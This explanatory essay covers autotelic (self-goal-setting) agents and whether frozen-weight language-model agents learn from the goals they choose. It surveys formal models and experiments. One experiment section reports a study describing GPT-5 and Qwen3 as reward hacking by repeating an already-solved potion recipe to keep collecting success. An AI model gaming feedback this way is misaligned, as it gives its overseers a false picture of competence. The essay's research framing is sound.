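# Frozen-Weight Language-Model Agents and the Link Between Self-Set Goals and Learning

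## What is an autotelic agent, and how do its goals and its learning depend on each other?

An autotelic agent sets and pursues its own goals. The idea belongs to developmental robotics, which models robot learning on how children learn, and to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Researchers in both fields hoped to build machines that could learn to do many things in an unfamiliar environment without being assigned a task. Such a machine would pick something to attempt, practise it, improve, and then pick something else, much as a child does at play. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) still describes autotelic methods as ones that let agents generate, select and practise their own goals.

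Language models have made the idea harder to apply. An agent built on a language model can also choose a project and work at it, but its developer has normally fixed the underlying neural network before release, and nothing the agent does afterwards changes that network. (Some research systems do train language models on problems the models generate themselves, but ordinary deployment does not.) As a result, according to *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, 2026), an agent that resolves a difficult request today starts from zero when the same request comes back tomorrow. Such an agent seems to set its own goals without learning from its work on them.

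According to Merriam-Webster's *Definition of autotelic*, the word comes from the Greek for "self" and "end" and means having a purpose in, and not apart from, itself. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi applied it to activities that painters, rock climbers and surgeons often take up for their own sake, without regard to money or status. Luc Steels, in *The Architecture of Flow*, then extended the term to artificial "autotelic agents" with an inner drive towards self-development.

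### Policy, weights, context and scaffold

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s, in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*. For a robot arm, the state might be a camera image plus the joint angles, and the action might be a motor command. A language-model agent receives the state as text and outputs its action as text, some of which other software then executes.

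In most modern agents, a neural network implements the policy. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A language model also has a context window, the text it can take into account at one time. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write the policy as π_θ(· | c), where θ is the weights and c is the context. Experience can therefore affect later behaviour by changing θ or c.

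Frozen weights stay the same while the model is in use, whatever it does or reads. Freezing them holds θ constant but lets c change, so the same model may act differently on Tuesday than on Monday because its context contains different text. However, the context window is limited in size, and a reset empties it.

The scaffold is the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, files and prompts. *SIA* (2026) counts as scaffold (or "harness") every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output, including the system prompt and the code that runs the model's tool calls. According to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), developers first attributed an agent's capabilities to its weights, later to its prompts and contexts, and now increasingly to this surrounding infrastructure. A claim that an agent has or has not changed therefore needs to specify whether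 it concerns the weights, the context or the scaffold.

### Goals and skills in a world without rewards

The standard formal account of autotelic agents comes from a survey by Cédric Colas, Tristan Karch, Olivier Sigaud and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, start from a definition in psychology, on which a goal is a mental representation of some future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. They turn it into a pair:

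g = (z_g, R_g)

The first element, z_g, is a compact representation of the goal, called a goal embedding. The second, R_g, is a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards the goal. For example, if a robot has to push a block to a certain spot on a table, z_g is the pair of target coordinates. R_g can return 1 if the block is less than a threshold distance ε from the target and 0 otherwise, or it can return a reward that rises steadily as the block gets closer.

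Goals can also be expressed as sentences. In some of the systems that Colas and colleagues survey, z_g represents a sentence, such as an instruction to put a cylinder in a drawer, and R_g is a classifier that detects whether the current state satisfies it. The definition requires both z_g and R_g, whether the goal is a sentence or a set of coordinates. By this definition, an agent that produces the sentence "become good at chess" but cannot tell whether it is making progress has only part of a goal, because it lacks R_g.

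A skill is a goal paired with a policy that reaches it. To avoid training a separate network for every goal, researchers usually train one goal-conditioned policy, written Π_G, which takes the current state and the goal as inputs and returns an action suited to that goal. The set of goals and this policy together form the agent's repertoire of skills. Goals are distinct from skills because an agent can represent any number of goals that it has no policy to reach.

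Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process with five components, {S, A, T, ρ₀, R}. S is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state after a given action, ρ₀ gives the probability of each starting state, and R is the reward function, which an engineer has written to define success. Colas and colleagues call the problem that autotelic agents face intrinsically motivated skills acquisition, and they define its environment without a reward function, as {S, A, T, ρ₀}. The environment still determines what happens when the agent acts, but it doesn't score the result.

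An autotelic agent therefore has to do all of its own scoring. As Nisioti and colleagues put it, the agent contains its own reward function and a mechanism for sampling goals, whereas in classical reinforcement learning the reward function is part of the environment. Autotelic agents differ from two similar kinds of agent. One kind can pursue a variety of goals but receives each one from an experimenter. The other, often called curious, rewards itself for novelty or for errors in its own predictions, so it has an internal motive but doesn't represent a goal.

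Whether an agent counts as autotelic can depend on where one draws its boundary. Colas and colleagues give the example of Agent57, which selects how heavily to weigh external reward against intrinsic reward at the start of each training episode. Its developers presented this selection as a reward-shaping technique separate from the agent. If one treats the weighting as a goal and the selection mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 is autotelic.

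### The loop, step by step

Colas and colleagues give the general procedure as an algorithm. The agent starts with an empty memory M and four randomly initialised parts: a goal-conditioned policy Π_G, a goal-conditioned reward function R_G, a goal space Z_G (the goals it can represent) and a goal sampler GS, which picks a goal from that space. It then repeats the steps below. The example of the robot and its block is not part of the original algorithm.

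1. **Observe.** The environment resets and the agent receives the starting state s₀. The block lies at the left of the table.
2. **Sample a goal.** The goal sampler picks an embedding, z_g = GS(s₀, Z_G). The robot is to get the block into the right-hand corner.
3. **Act.** The agent follows its policy for that goal, Π_G(· | z_g), until the attempt ends. The arm pushes too gently and the block stops in the middle of the table.
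4. **Store the transitions.** Each transition (s, a, s′), meaning a state, the action taken in it and the state that followed, goes into memory.
5. **Relabel in hindsight.** The agent draws a batch of transitions from memory and attaches goals to them, which may differ from the goals it was pursuing at the time. The push failed as a way to reach the corner, but it is a good example of how to get a block to the middle.
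6. **Compute internal rewards.** The agent applies its own reward function to the relabelled transitions, r = R_G(s, a, s′ | z_g). Under the goal "middle of the table", the push earns a reward.
7. **Update the policy.** Reinforcement learning on these rewarded transitions makes the robot more likely to push gently when it wants the block in the middle.
8. **Update the goal space.** The agent revises its representation of goals, for instance to include places where it has now seen the block come to rest.
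9. **Update the reward function.** The agent revises how it measures achievement.
10. **Update the goal sampler.** The agent changes how often it will pick each goal from now on.

When the loop ends, the algorithm returns the policy, the reward function and the goal space, which together make up the repertoire.

Relabelling is possible only if the reward function is inside the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward for each transition but has no access to the function that computes it, so it cannot work out what the same action would have earned under another goal. An agent that has the reward function R_G can, which lets it learn about one goal from a failed attempt at another. Colas and colleagues say this dramatically increases how much such agents learn from a given amount of experience.

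Few systems implement every step in full. In most, an engineer supplies the goal space and the reward function, and the agent learns only the policy, with or without an adaptive goal sampler. Colas and colleagues accept the word "autotelic" for any architecture in which the agent selects its own goals. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) defines autotelicity as the ability to set one's own goals and to learn to achieve them with one's own learning signals. Whether selecting its own goals is enough to make an agent autotelic remains in dispute.

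### From goals to learning, and from learning to goals

In this loop, goals affect learning through the data the agent collects. The goal guides the policy's behaviour, the behaviour determines which transitions enter the memory, and the updates can use only those transitions. A robot that never aims at the drawer will gather little experience of drawers. Hindsight relabelling weakens this dependence, because the robot may bump the drawer open while pursuing another goal and can then learn from that, but it still has to go near the drawer.

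An experiment by Nisioti and colleagues isolates this effect. They placed two agents in a shared space where some goals required both to act. In their illustration, a door opens only when each of its locks meets the matching key, and each agent can carry only one key. Both agents drew goals at random from the same fixed set. When they drew independently, they seldom pursued the same cooperative goal at the same time, and they failed to master the full range of goals. The researchers then controlled how often the two agents' goals coincided during training and found that performance was highly correlated with that frequency. Although the agents could represent all the goals throughout, the goals they mastered depended on which ones they pursued and when.

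Learning influences goals in several ways. In one, the goal sampler adapts to the agent's performance. A large goal space contains trivial goals, impossible goals, and goals that the agent sometimes reaches by luck but never gets better at. Practising any of these teaches the agent little, so many systems shift their sampling towards goals where practice seems likely to help. GoalGAN, for example, gives each goal a feasibility score, the share of attempts in which the agent reached it, and trains a generator to propose goals whose scores fall in a middle range. Sigaud and colleagues describe something similar in children, who avoid spending too long on goals that are too easy or too difficult, and whose interest in a given goal changes over time.

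Learning also changes which goals are available. An agent can reach some goals only after it has mastered more basic skills. In many systems, the agent also draws its goals from situations it has already encountered, or from the output of a model trained on them, so new experience gives it new goals. Colas and colleagues consider this a serious limit because such an agent can only set goals that resemble its past. One exception among the systems they describe is IMAGINE, which recombines parts of goals expressed in language to create goals outside its experience.

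Where both influences operate, the result is a closed loop: pursuing self-set goals changes competence, and the changed competence changes which goals the agent sets next. In shorthand, let C stand for the agent's competence across all its goals and g for the goal of a given round. Then

C(next) = F(C, g) and g(next) ~ GS(s₀, C(next)),

where F is whatever the updates do with the experience gained, and the sign ~ means that the sampler draws the next goal at random with probabilities that depend on what stands in the brackets.

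Steels described the same loop in psychological terms. In Csikszentmihalyi's theory, people enjoy an activity most when its challenge matches their skill. Too much challenge makes them anxious and too little bores them. The balance never lasts, because practice raises skill until the activity becomes boring and the person has to find a harder one. Steels proposed to build this into machines by giving them internal sensors for skill and challenge, along with a way to adjust the challenge. His scheme relies on skill changing with exercise and decaying without it. If skill never changed, the agent could find a suitable level of challenge and stay there indefinitely.

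Either direction of dependence can also exist without the other. Agents that draw goals at random from a fixed list, as in the first part of Nisioti and colleagues' experiment, learn from the goals they pursue, but what they learn doesn't affect which goals they choose. The table lists the possible combinations of the two updates that matter most here.

| Policy updates | Goal sampler updates | Result |
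|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Closed loop: practice changes competence, and competence steers the choice of goals |
| Yes | No | The agent improves, but its way of choosing goals stays the same |
| No | Yes | The choice of goals shifts, while the ability to reach them does not |
| No | No | The agent goes on choosing and pursuing goals with the abilities it started with |

### What remains when the updates are gone

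Deleting the last four steps of the algorithm would leave the policy, goal space, reward function and goal sampler at their initial values. The agent would still observe its surroundings, pick a goal, act on it and store the transitions. It could also relabel the transitions and compute rewards, but nothing would use the results. The memory would keep growing, but neither the goal sampler nor the policy takes it as an input. When the loop ended, the algorithm would return the same repertoire it started with.

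The agents that Colas and colleagues had in mind start from random values, so without updates they would pick arbitrary goals and never get better at reaching them. But a language model already has many skills and a broad stock of possible goals from its training before release. An agent built on one can therefore run the loop without updates and still look accomplished, since it may choose sensible goals and reach a fair number of them.

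The agent's goals may also vary a good deal, because the goal sampler still takes the starting state as an input. In a world that does not reset between attempts, the agent's actions change that state. If it builds a wall today, it may decide to add a roof tomorrow. This is development in the world, with no change in the agent's abilities, but from outside the two can look the same, so a changing series of goals is weak evidence of learning.

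The measures that Colas and colleagues list for evaluating autotelic agents include exploration, such as how much of the environment the agent has covered, and generalisation, meaning its success on goals that the experimenter kept out of its practice. Generalisation is better evidence of learning. An agent that is never updated can keep covering new ground until none is left, but its success rate on the held-out goals, tested each time from the same starting conditions, can change only by chance.

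### A goal sampler on a frozen policy

The least obvious of the four cases is the one in which the goal sampler adapts but the policy does not. A small calculation with hypothetical figures makes it clearer.

Learning progress is the change in an agent's success rate on a goal over recent practice. Many systems in the survey by Colas and colleagues estimate learning progress for different regions of the goal space and favour the regions where its absolute value is highest. They use the absolute value so that the agent also returns to goals it has become worse at, for example through forgetting. The following example has an agent with three goals and assumes, for now, that the agent knows its true success rates.

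| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the block to the middle | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Stack one block on another | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Balance a block on its corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sampler that follows learning progress picks stacking. It skips pushing because the agent has nearly mastered it, and balancing because practice has brought no success. The closed loop is working as its designers intended, because improvement at stacking leads the agent to practice stacking more. Once that improvement levels off, the agent will turn to something else.

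Now freeze the policy, so that the true success rate at stacking is 0.30 and stays there. True learning progress is zero for all three goals. The agent does not know the true rates, though, and has to estimate them from its attempts. Say it compares its last ten attempts with the ten before. The success rate in a block of n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variances of the two blocks add up, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of

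√(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 10) = √0.042 ≈ 0.20.

Chance alone thus produces differences about as large as the real improvement in the table. Based on exact binomial probabilities, two such blocks differ by 0.20 or more, in either direction, in about 46 per cent of comparisons. The rises and falls do not cancel out, because the sampler uses absolute values and so both count as progress. On average, the frozen agent's measured learning progress will be about 0.16 on a goal where it has made none.

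The sampler will therefore keep choosing goals based on noise. Its choices will not look random, because the amount of noise depends on how difficult the goal is. The same formula gives a standard deviation of exactly zero for an impossible goal, a maximum of about 0.22 for a goal that the agent reaches half the time, and about 0.10 for a goal with a true success rate of 0.95. The sampler will thus tend to prefer goals of middling difficulty, as a well-designed curriculum would for an agent that was learning. Someone who saw only the list of chosen goals could easily mistake it for such a curriculum.

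Longer blocks reduce the noise but still give the sampler no basis for preferring one goal to another. At a true success rate of 0.30, the standard deviation of the learning-progress estimate falls to about 0.06 with 100 attempts per block and about 0.02 with 1,000. The estimates for all three goals then shrink towards their true value of zero. Short blocks also produce noisy estimates for an agent that is learning, but its gains add up from block to block, so longer measurement reveals them.

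The calculation assumes a fixed policy, meaning that every attempt starts with the same weights and the same context. Freezing the weights does not keep the context the same. If a language-model agent begins its eleventh attempt at stacking with a record of the first ten in its context window, then c has changed in π_θ(· | c), and the true success rate may no longer be 0.30.

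## What do language models with frozen weights do when they choose their own goals?

The robot in that calculation chose from a list of three goals it was given. Since 2025, several researchers have given language models a freer choice of goals and recorded what the models did. The weights stayed fixed in these experiments, so the models could carry information from one attempt to the next only through the context window or files.

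### Ten cycles with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each (18 runs). The system prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could "do what you want". An ordinary agent stops when it finishes its task, but this scaffold called the model again as soon as it responded, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote itself a private note for the next. It could also save entries in a small database and message a human operator, who replied briefly, but it could not run code.

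Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent invented a project and worked through it much as an engineer would. In another seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. In the remaining four, it ran experiments on itself. One Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, for example, predicted it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it began by rereading its stored description of itself, then decided to predict only the general type of its next action.

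The choice depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all six of their runs, Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three of its runs, and Grok 4 did something different each time. Three runs per model is a small sample. Szeider also kept the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, at 0.2 or lower, so some repetition was likely, though Grok 4 varied even at zero.

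In the first two cycles of one o3 run, labelled O3-B, the agent set itself the goal of building "a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration" and chose ant colonies as its subject. Computer scientists have long used ants as a model for search algorithms. Simulated ants mark good routes with a "pheromone" that later ants tend to follow, and the marks evaporate so that poor routes fade. In cycles 3 to 5, the agent proposed adding a negative pheromone to repel ants from bad routes, and wrote pseudocode for the algorithm. It spent the next two cycles using a toy problem with only two edges to work out mathematically when the algorithm would be stable. In cycles 8 and 9, it planned an experiment in a simulated grid and wrote the Python program for it. It could not run the program, so it spent the last cycle working through the code by reasoning alone. It predicted that the negative pheromone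 would reduce failures, and found four bugs that it planned to fix.

In most respects, the agent was pursuing a self-set goal. But as Colas and colleagues define it, a goal includes a way to tell whether it has been reached. The agent had a sensible criterion (fewer failures in the grid) but couldn't apply it, so its verdict on its own algorithm was only a prediction. The objective was also less original than it seems, because the phrase "continuous exploration" came from the system prompt.

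The project could continue from cycle to cycle without any lasting learning, because the scaffold gave o3 its full history of messages and thoughts each time. o3 could therefore still read its pseudocode when it wrote the program. After a run, only the log and the database remained, and o3 wrote an average of about 19,000 characters to the database per run. Szeider did not test later competence, for example by giving o3 the same set of search problems before and after the project, or by starting a new session with only the database to see whether the agent could continue its work.

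The agents' own accounts cannot replace such a test. Several agents reported insights or a sense of accomplishment, but these reports depend on what is in the context. After the tenth cycle, Szeider gave each history to all six models and asked them to rate their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (full human-level sapience). Grok 4 gave an average of 1.0 with its own histories in context and 9.3 with those of Claude Sonnet 4. *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026) describes a later experiment in which four models kept submitting data that the software always rejected. Calling a tool that only returned a reassuring message lowered their ratings of how unpleasant the task was by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale, although the task was still impossible. An agent's statement that it has learned something may be just as sensitive to wording.

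### A small model with a file for a memory

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) emptied the agent's context between runs. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion weights. At the start of each run it proposed a task, then wrote and ran code to solve it, and stored a summary in a file that served as its long-term memory. The next run began with an empty message buffer, but the agent still had the memory file and anything else it had left in its working directory. The system prompt encouraged it to be curious, read the files around it and write down its progress.

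The agent solved its self-chosen tasks very well, but the tasks were dull. Without supervision, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square and perfect numbers. These are common exercises in programming courses, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choices to the statistical patterns in the model's training data. The agent looked through its directory only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files.

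The agent's notes also affected which tasks it chose. Sometimes it finished a task without recording that it had, or recorded only the result, and then proposed the same task in the next run. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its choice in the next run, but it never saved the request, so the adjustment soon disappeared.

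In terms of the autotelic loop, the file affected which goals the agent chose, but there is no sign that it improved the agent's ability to reach them. A model that can write a prime checker on its first attempt has little to gain from writing one. The agent ended up with more programs, but no measurement showed that it had become better at programming.

Nachkov and colleagues studied one small model and described its failures without counting how often each occurred. A larger model might well keep better notes, but it would not necessarily choose more varied projects. In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Ou (2026) describes an informal experiment with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent started with a clean computer and no goal, and restarted after every round to find a new goal in what the last round had left behind. Over repeated fresh starts,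 Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules, while Codex always built a to-do app. Only details such as the programming language varied.

The goals in Ou's experiment did develop. Claude added new displays and rules to its simulation because the existing one was there to extend. But the files that made this possible also made further work harder. By the 42nd round both programs were unmaintainable, and Claude's had become a single file tens of thousands of lines long. A guideline to spend roughly 80 per cent of the effort on consolidating and 20 per cent on exploring led Claude to develop one line of work in depth instead of adding many shallow features. Ou doesn't report the number of fresh starts or any measure of code quality, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

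### Six potions and a surprise test

Measuring what an agent has learned is easier when it has few goals to choose from. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026) adapts an alchemy game from cognitive science in which each goal is to brew one of six potions. On each trial, the player picks a potion, chooses two or four ingredients in order, and learns whether the flask has filled. Each potion has one fixed recipe that the player must discover. Some recipes share hidden structure, so solving one can help with another.

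The game opens with 12 practice trials on assigned potions, followed by 144 trials in which players choose their own potions. Players then take an unannounced test, in which they attempt each of the six potions four times, along with two new potions whose recipes follow from the others. Molinaro and colleagues compared 175 people with five models, running each model 50 times. Four were general-purpose models, and the fifth, Centaur, is a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments. The models played in text, with a record of all earlier trials in the prompt.

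The test is necessary because a player who chooses the goals also chooses how hard the practice will be. If a player finds one recipe and brews that potion for the rest of the game, its success rate in the free trials will approach 100 per cent, even though it knows only one of the six recipes. In the test, the experimenters assign the potions, so the player cannot avoid the ones it has not learned.

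The score of such a player is easy to estimate. In the example configuration that Molinaro and colleagues print, four potions need two ingredients and two need four. With four ingredients to choose from, a random guess is right one time in 12 for a short recipe and one time in 24 for a long one. A player that knows one short recipe and guesses the other five should therefore score

1/6 + (3 × 1/12 + 2 × 1/24)/6 ≈ 0.22.

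GPT-5 scored 0.22. The table gives average results for all the players, including a later check with GPT-5.4. The last column is the share of free trials on which the player chose the same potion as on the trial before.

| Player | Success in free trials | Success in test, six known potions | Success in test, two new potions | Same goal again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
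| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4, in a browser | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.84 |

People did better in the test than in the free trials, as one would expect if they spent much of that practice on recipes they had not yet worked out. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern and learned nearly every recipe. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during practice but far less often in the test, because they mostly repeated an easy potion they had already solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but usually had not found the recipe. In every run, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. Centaur switched goals more often than people did but still learned very little, so varying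 goals does not guarantee learning.

Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B as a form of reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to keep getting positive feedback. Most people explored, even though the instructions never asked them to learn all six recipes and they received no extra payment for doing so. One could still argue that repeating a success is a reasonable way to play a game about making potions. The result is evidence about what the models tend to do when left to choose, and much weaker evidence about what they could learn if asked to.

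The models' preferences were fairly hard to change. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to reason step by step, its success in the free trials rose to 0.99, but its test score reached only 0.32. Telling models to act as the original student participants made little difference. The framing affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 more, and its test score rose to 0.36 when acrobatic moves replaced the potions. In a separate game, players filled fishing nets and lost their progress if they switched to another animal. People tended to stick with a goal for too long. GPT-5 stuck with a goal even longer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its initial choice in only 10 of 40 runs.

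The check with GPT-5.4 used the web version of the game, which the model played through a browser much as a person would. GPT-5.4 tended to choose the same potion and ingredients again whether or not they had worked. Its poor scores show that a newer model does not necessarily explore more, although GPT-5.4 also had to read the screen correctly, which complicates the comparison with GPT-5.

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect test score is not evidence of lasting learning, because the record of earlier trials stayed in the prompt throughout the test and the model could look up every recipe it had found. When the researchers shortened that record, most models did worse in the free trials, the test or both. Nobody tested the models after a context reset, but a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to discover the recipes again, because the experimenters had randomised the ingredients and their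 order.

### Larger samples and newer models

Later experiments used more runs or newer models, but they also changed the environment, so none is an exact replication. The largest, *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), gave ten models a folder of realistic working files from a public service, such as a hospital's staffing tables or a city's budget proposals. The files contained problems an agent could work on, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the records. In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns, the prompt let the models choose what to do, and one version included the words "Do what you want."

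In 80.3 per cent of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it hit the turn or time limit. Agents read the records in nearly all of these runs but produced an artifact or a self-chosen task in only 18.7 per cent. Over the whole experiment, which included 600 runs with an explicit task, agents spent more than a quarter of all turns rereading files. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. The scaffold offered no way to ask for one, so some of this inactivity may come from agents that would have checked with a user first.

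Models again differed widely. Apertus-8B, a small open model, produced something in 90 per cent of its open-ended runs, but over half of all its runs left only boilerplate such as a "hello world" file. Gemma-3-12B produced nothing. Most models in the panel were small or older, so these rates are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

Claude Sonnet 4 appears in both this experiment and Szeider's, so we can compare its behaviour in different surroundings. In Szeider's experiment, it had a database, an operator and no files to work on, and it spent all three of its runs on self-inquiry or philosophy. When Kozachek and Srivastava gave it a folder of public-service records, it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. It produced something in 32.2 per cent of runs with the records and in 10.7 per cent with an almost empty folder. The weights were the same throughout,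 so a model's "own" goals in one scaffold are a poor guide to its goals in another.

Instructions can suppress self-chosen activity as well. *OpenLife* (2026) follows six long-running agents on models that include Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. At first the agents did almost nothing except react to messages. Their software's default prompt described each agent as a personal assistant and included the words "You have no independent goals". Spontaneous activity rose steeply after the researchers reframed these instructions, but they had made several other changes during the run and could not separate the effects. In the thirty-hour island experiment of *Is this machine playing?*, agents on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 took up a much narrower range of activities than the Claude agents did, but the effects of the model and its software are similarly hard to separate.

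### What outlasts a session

When a session ends and its context is cleared, some of its products remain and others do not.

| Product of the session | After a context reset | How it can affect a later session |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts, such as programs, documents and other changes to the surroundings | Remain until someone removes them | The agent finds them and reads, runs or extends them |
| Written notes | Remain, with any errors and omissions | The agent or its scaffold puts them back into the context |
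| Logs of messages and actions | Remain if the scaffold saves them | The scaffold feeds them back to a model; otherwise only people read them |
| Unsaved contents of the context window | Disappear | They cannot |
| Changes to the weights | Do not exist, because no training took place | They cannot |

A product that survives a run may still be inaccurate or go unused. In Kozachek and Srivastava's study, Claude Sonnet 4 left a file that contradicted the records in 13.3 per cent of its open-ended runs. A later agent that trusted such a file would start out worse informed than one that had nothing to read. The prime checker that Qwen3-4B wrote can stay in its directory indefinitely, but if the memory file does not mention it and the agent does not look, the agent may write another on its next run.

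The session does not change o3's weights. If o3 received a routing problem the next day, with an empty context and no access to its database, it would have the same abilities as before it generated the idea of a negative pheromone.

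## Is self-chosen activity autotelic if nothing is learned from it?

Whether the ant project makes o3 an autotelic agent depends on how "autotelic" is defined, and researchers disagree about that. Some definitions in robotics require only that an agent select its own goals, while others also require it to learn to reach them. Psychologists and philosophers of play focus more on why someone does an activity than on what they learn from it. More recently, some cognitive scientists have argued that people benefit from inventing goals because goals help them think.

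### Two readings in one survey

Colas and colleagues describe autotelic agents in at least five places in their survey, and the descriptions differ.

| Place in the survey | What an autotelic agent does | Does it learn to reach its goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Learns to represent, generate, select and solve its own problems | Yes |
| Introduction | Is motivated to "represent, generate, pursue and master" its own goals | Yes, since mastery implies it |
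| List of definitions | Generates its own goals and learning signals | Implied at most |
| Statement of the problem | Learns to represent, generate, pursue and master its own goals, as children do | Yes |
| Description of the algorithms | Selects its own goals | Not stated |

In its last and most permissive description, the survey applies "autotelic" to "any architecture where the agent selects its own goals". The passage is about what an agent may have to learn besides its policy: how to represent goals, which goals are possible, which to pick, and how to score them. Picking goals is enough to make an agent a simple autotelic agent, and agents become more advanced as they take on the rest, with the aim of mastering a whole repertoire of goals.

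Colas and colleagues did not need to choose between the two readings. Their survey compares algorithms that train autotelic agents with similar algorithms in which an experimenter supplies the goals. These agents differ only in who picks the goals, and the survey notes that one can often make an agent with assigned goals autotelic by moving goal generation inside it. Because all the agents learn, the same ones count as autotelic under both readings. A language model with frozen weights could count as autotelic under one reading but not the other.

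Later work by some of the same researchers has not settled the matter. Sigaud and colleagues, a group that includes Colas and Oudeyer, make learning part of their definition of autotelicity, but then describe autotelic agents as able to "represent, generate and pursue their own goals", without mentioning mastery. *What Should I Do Now?*, a symposium summary by Colas, Chu and colleagues (2024), likewise describes people as autotelic agents who represent, generate and flexibly pursue their own goals. Answering the question therefore requires weighing the arguments for each reading, not just quoting a definition.

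### The case for selection alone

The Greek roots of "autotelic" mean "self" and "end" and don't refer to learning, which supports the permissive reading. A better argument starts from Colas and colleagues' view that how an agent handles goals is mostly independent of how it reaches them, with planning among the possible methods. A planner uses a model of the world to choose a sequence of actions. If that model is already accurate, the planner can reach a goal it has never attempted before without learning anything.

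Suppose the planner also picks its own goals. It starts projects, checks its progress and finishes some of them, just as a learning robot does. It seems arbitrary to deny that it is autotelic merely because it was competent from the beginning. A frozen language model is similar, since it can often write a working program for a problem that nobody has given it before.

This reading is too easy to satisfy. A thermostat that draws a new target temperature at random every morning would qualify, because it selects its own goal, represents that goal, has a thermometer to tell whether it has reached it, and has a simple policy for switching the boiler on and off.

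A defender could accept the thermostat as a trivial case, much as Colas and colleagues accept simple autotelic agents, or require intrinsic motivation, which the survey's list of definitions includes. But this requirement excludes the thermostat only if intrinsic motivation means more than a reward the machine gives itself, because an engineer could easily add such a reward with a counter that goes up by one whenever the room reaches the target.

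### The case for mastery

Those who think autotelic activity requires learning can cite the concept's original purpose. Sigaud and colleagues describe how children in free play discover new things they can do, make them their own goals, and try to understand and pursue them. Roboticists wanted to reproduce this process, and an agent that selected goals but never got better at reaching them would lack what they were trying to explain.

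A further argument concerns what makes a goal the agent's own. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) give a general account of agency that applies here. They argue that every goal-directed system begins with goals from its designer or evolution, and that an agent also develops new goals while pursuing those, always influenced by its individual history. For example, a capuchin monkey looking for food learns from its peers to crack things open with a stone. It may then set itself the goal of cracking open other objects, including kinds it has never seen its peers try.

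By this standard, the repeated choices in Ou's informal experiment look less like the agents' own, since they seem to have come from the type of model rather than from each agent's past. However, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do not require changes to the weights. They accept that the "generative agents" of Park and colleagues, simulated townspeople that run on ChatGPT and store their memories as text, fit their model of agency inside the simulation. Their argument shows at most that an agent's past must affect its goals, not that the agent must become more skilled.

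The mastery reading also leaves unclear whether the agent must be improving now, have improved in the past, or be able to improve.

If an autotelic agent must be improving now, a robot stops being autotelic whenever it masters a goal and becomes autotelic again when it starts on a harder one. If past improvement is enough, almost any trained system with a goal sampler qualifies. o3 learned a great deal before its release, but its developer chose the training. Sigaud and colleagues require an agent to learn from its own learning signals, so o3's training does not count.

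The ability to improve is the most defensible requirement, and it fits their definition of autotelicity as an ability. But suppose two copies of o3 work through the ant project and produce the same text, and only one belongs to a system that will update its weights overnight. Oddly, this requirement makes only that copy autotelic, although both did the same things during the project. A defender can reasonably reply that the word describes an agent over its whole life, not its work on a single project, but that leaves open what to call that work.

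### Doing something for its own sake

For Csikszentmihalyi, an activity is autotelic if people do it with no expectation of a future benefit. The blog post *Experiencing the Autotelic* (2022) quotes his examples. Playing the stock market to prove one's skill at forecasting is autotelic, but playing it to make money is not, even if the player ends up with the same amount. Teaching children because one enjoys their company is autotelic, but teaching them in order to produce good citizens is not. An observer could not tell the two teachers apart, because they differ only in their reasons.

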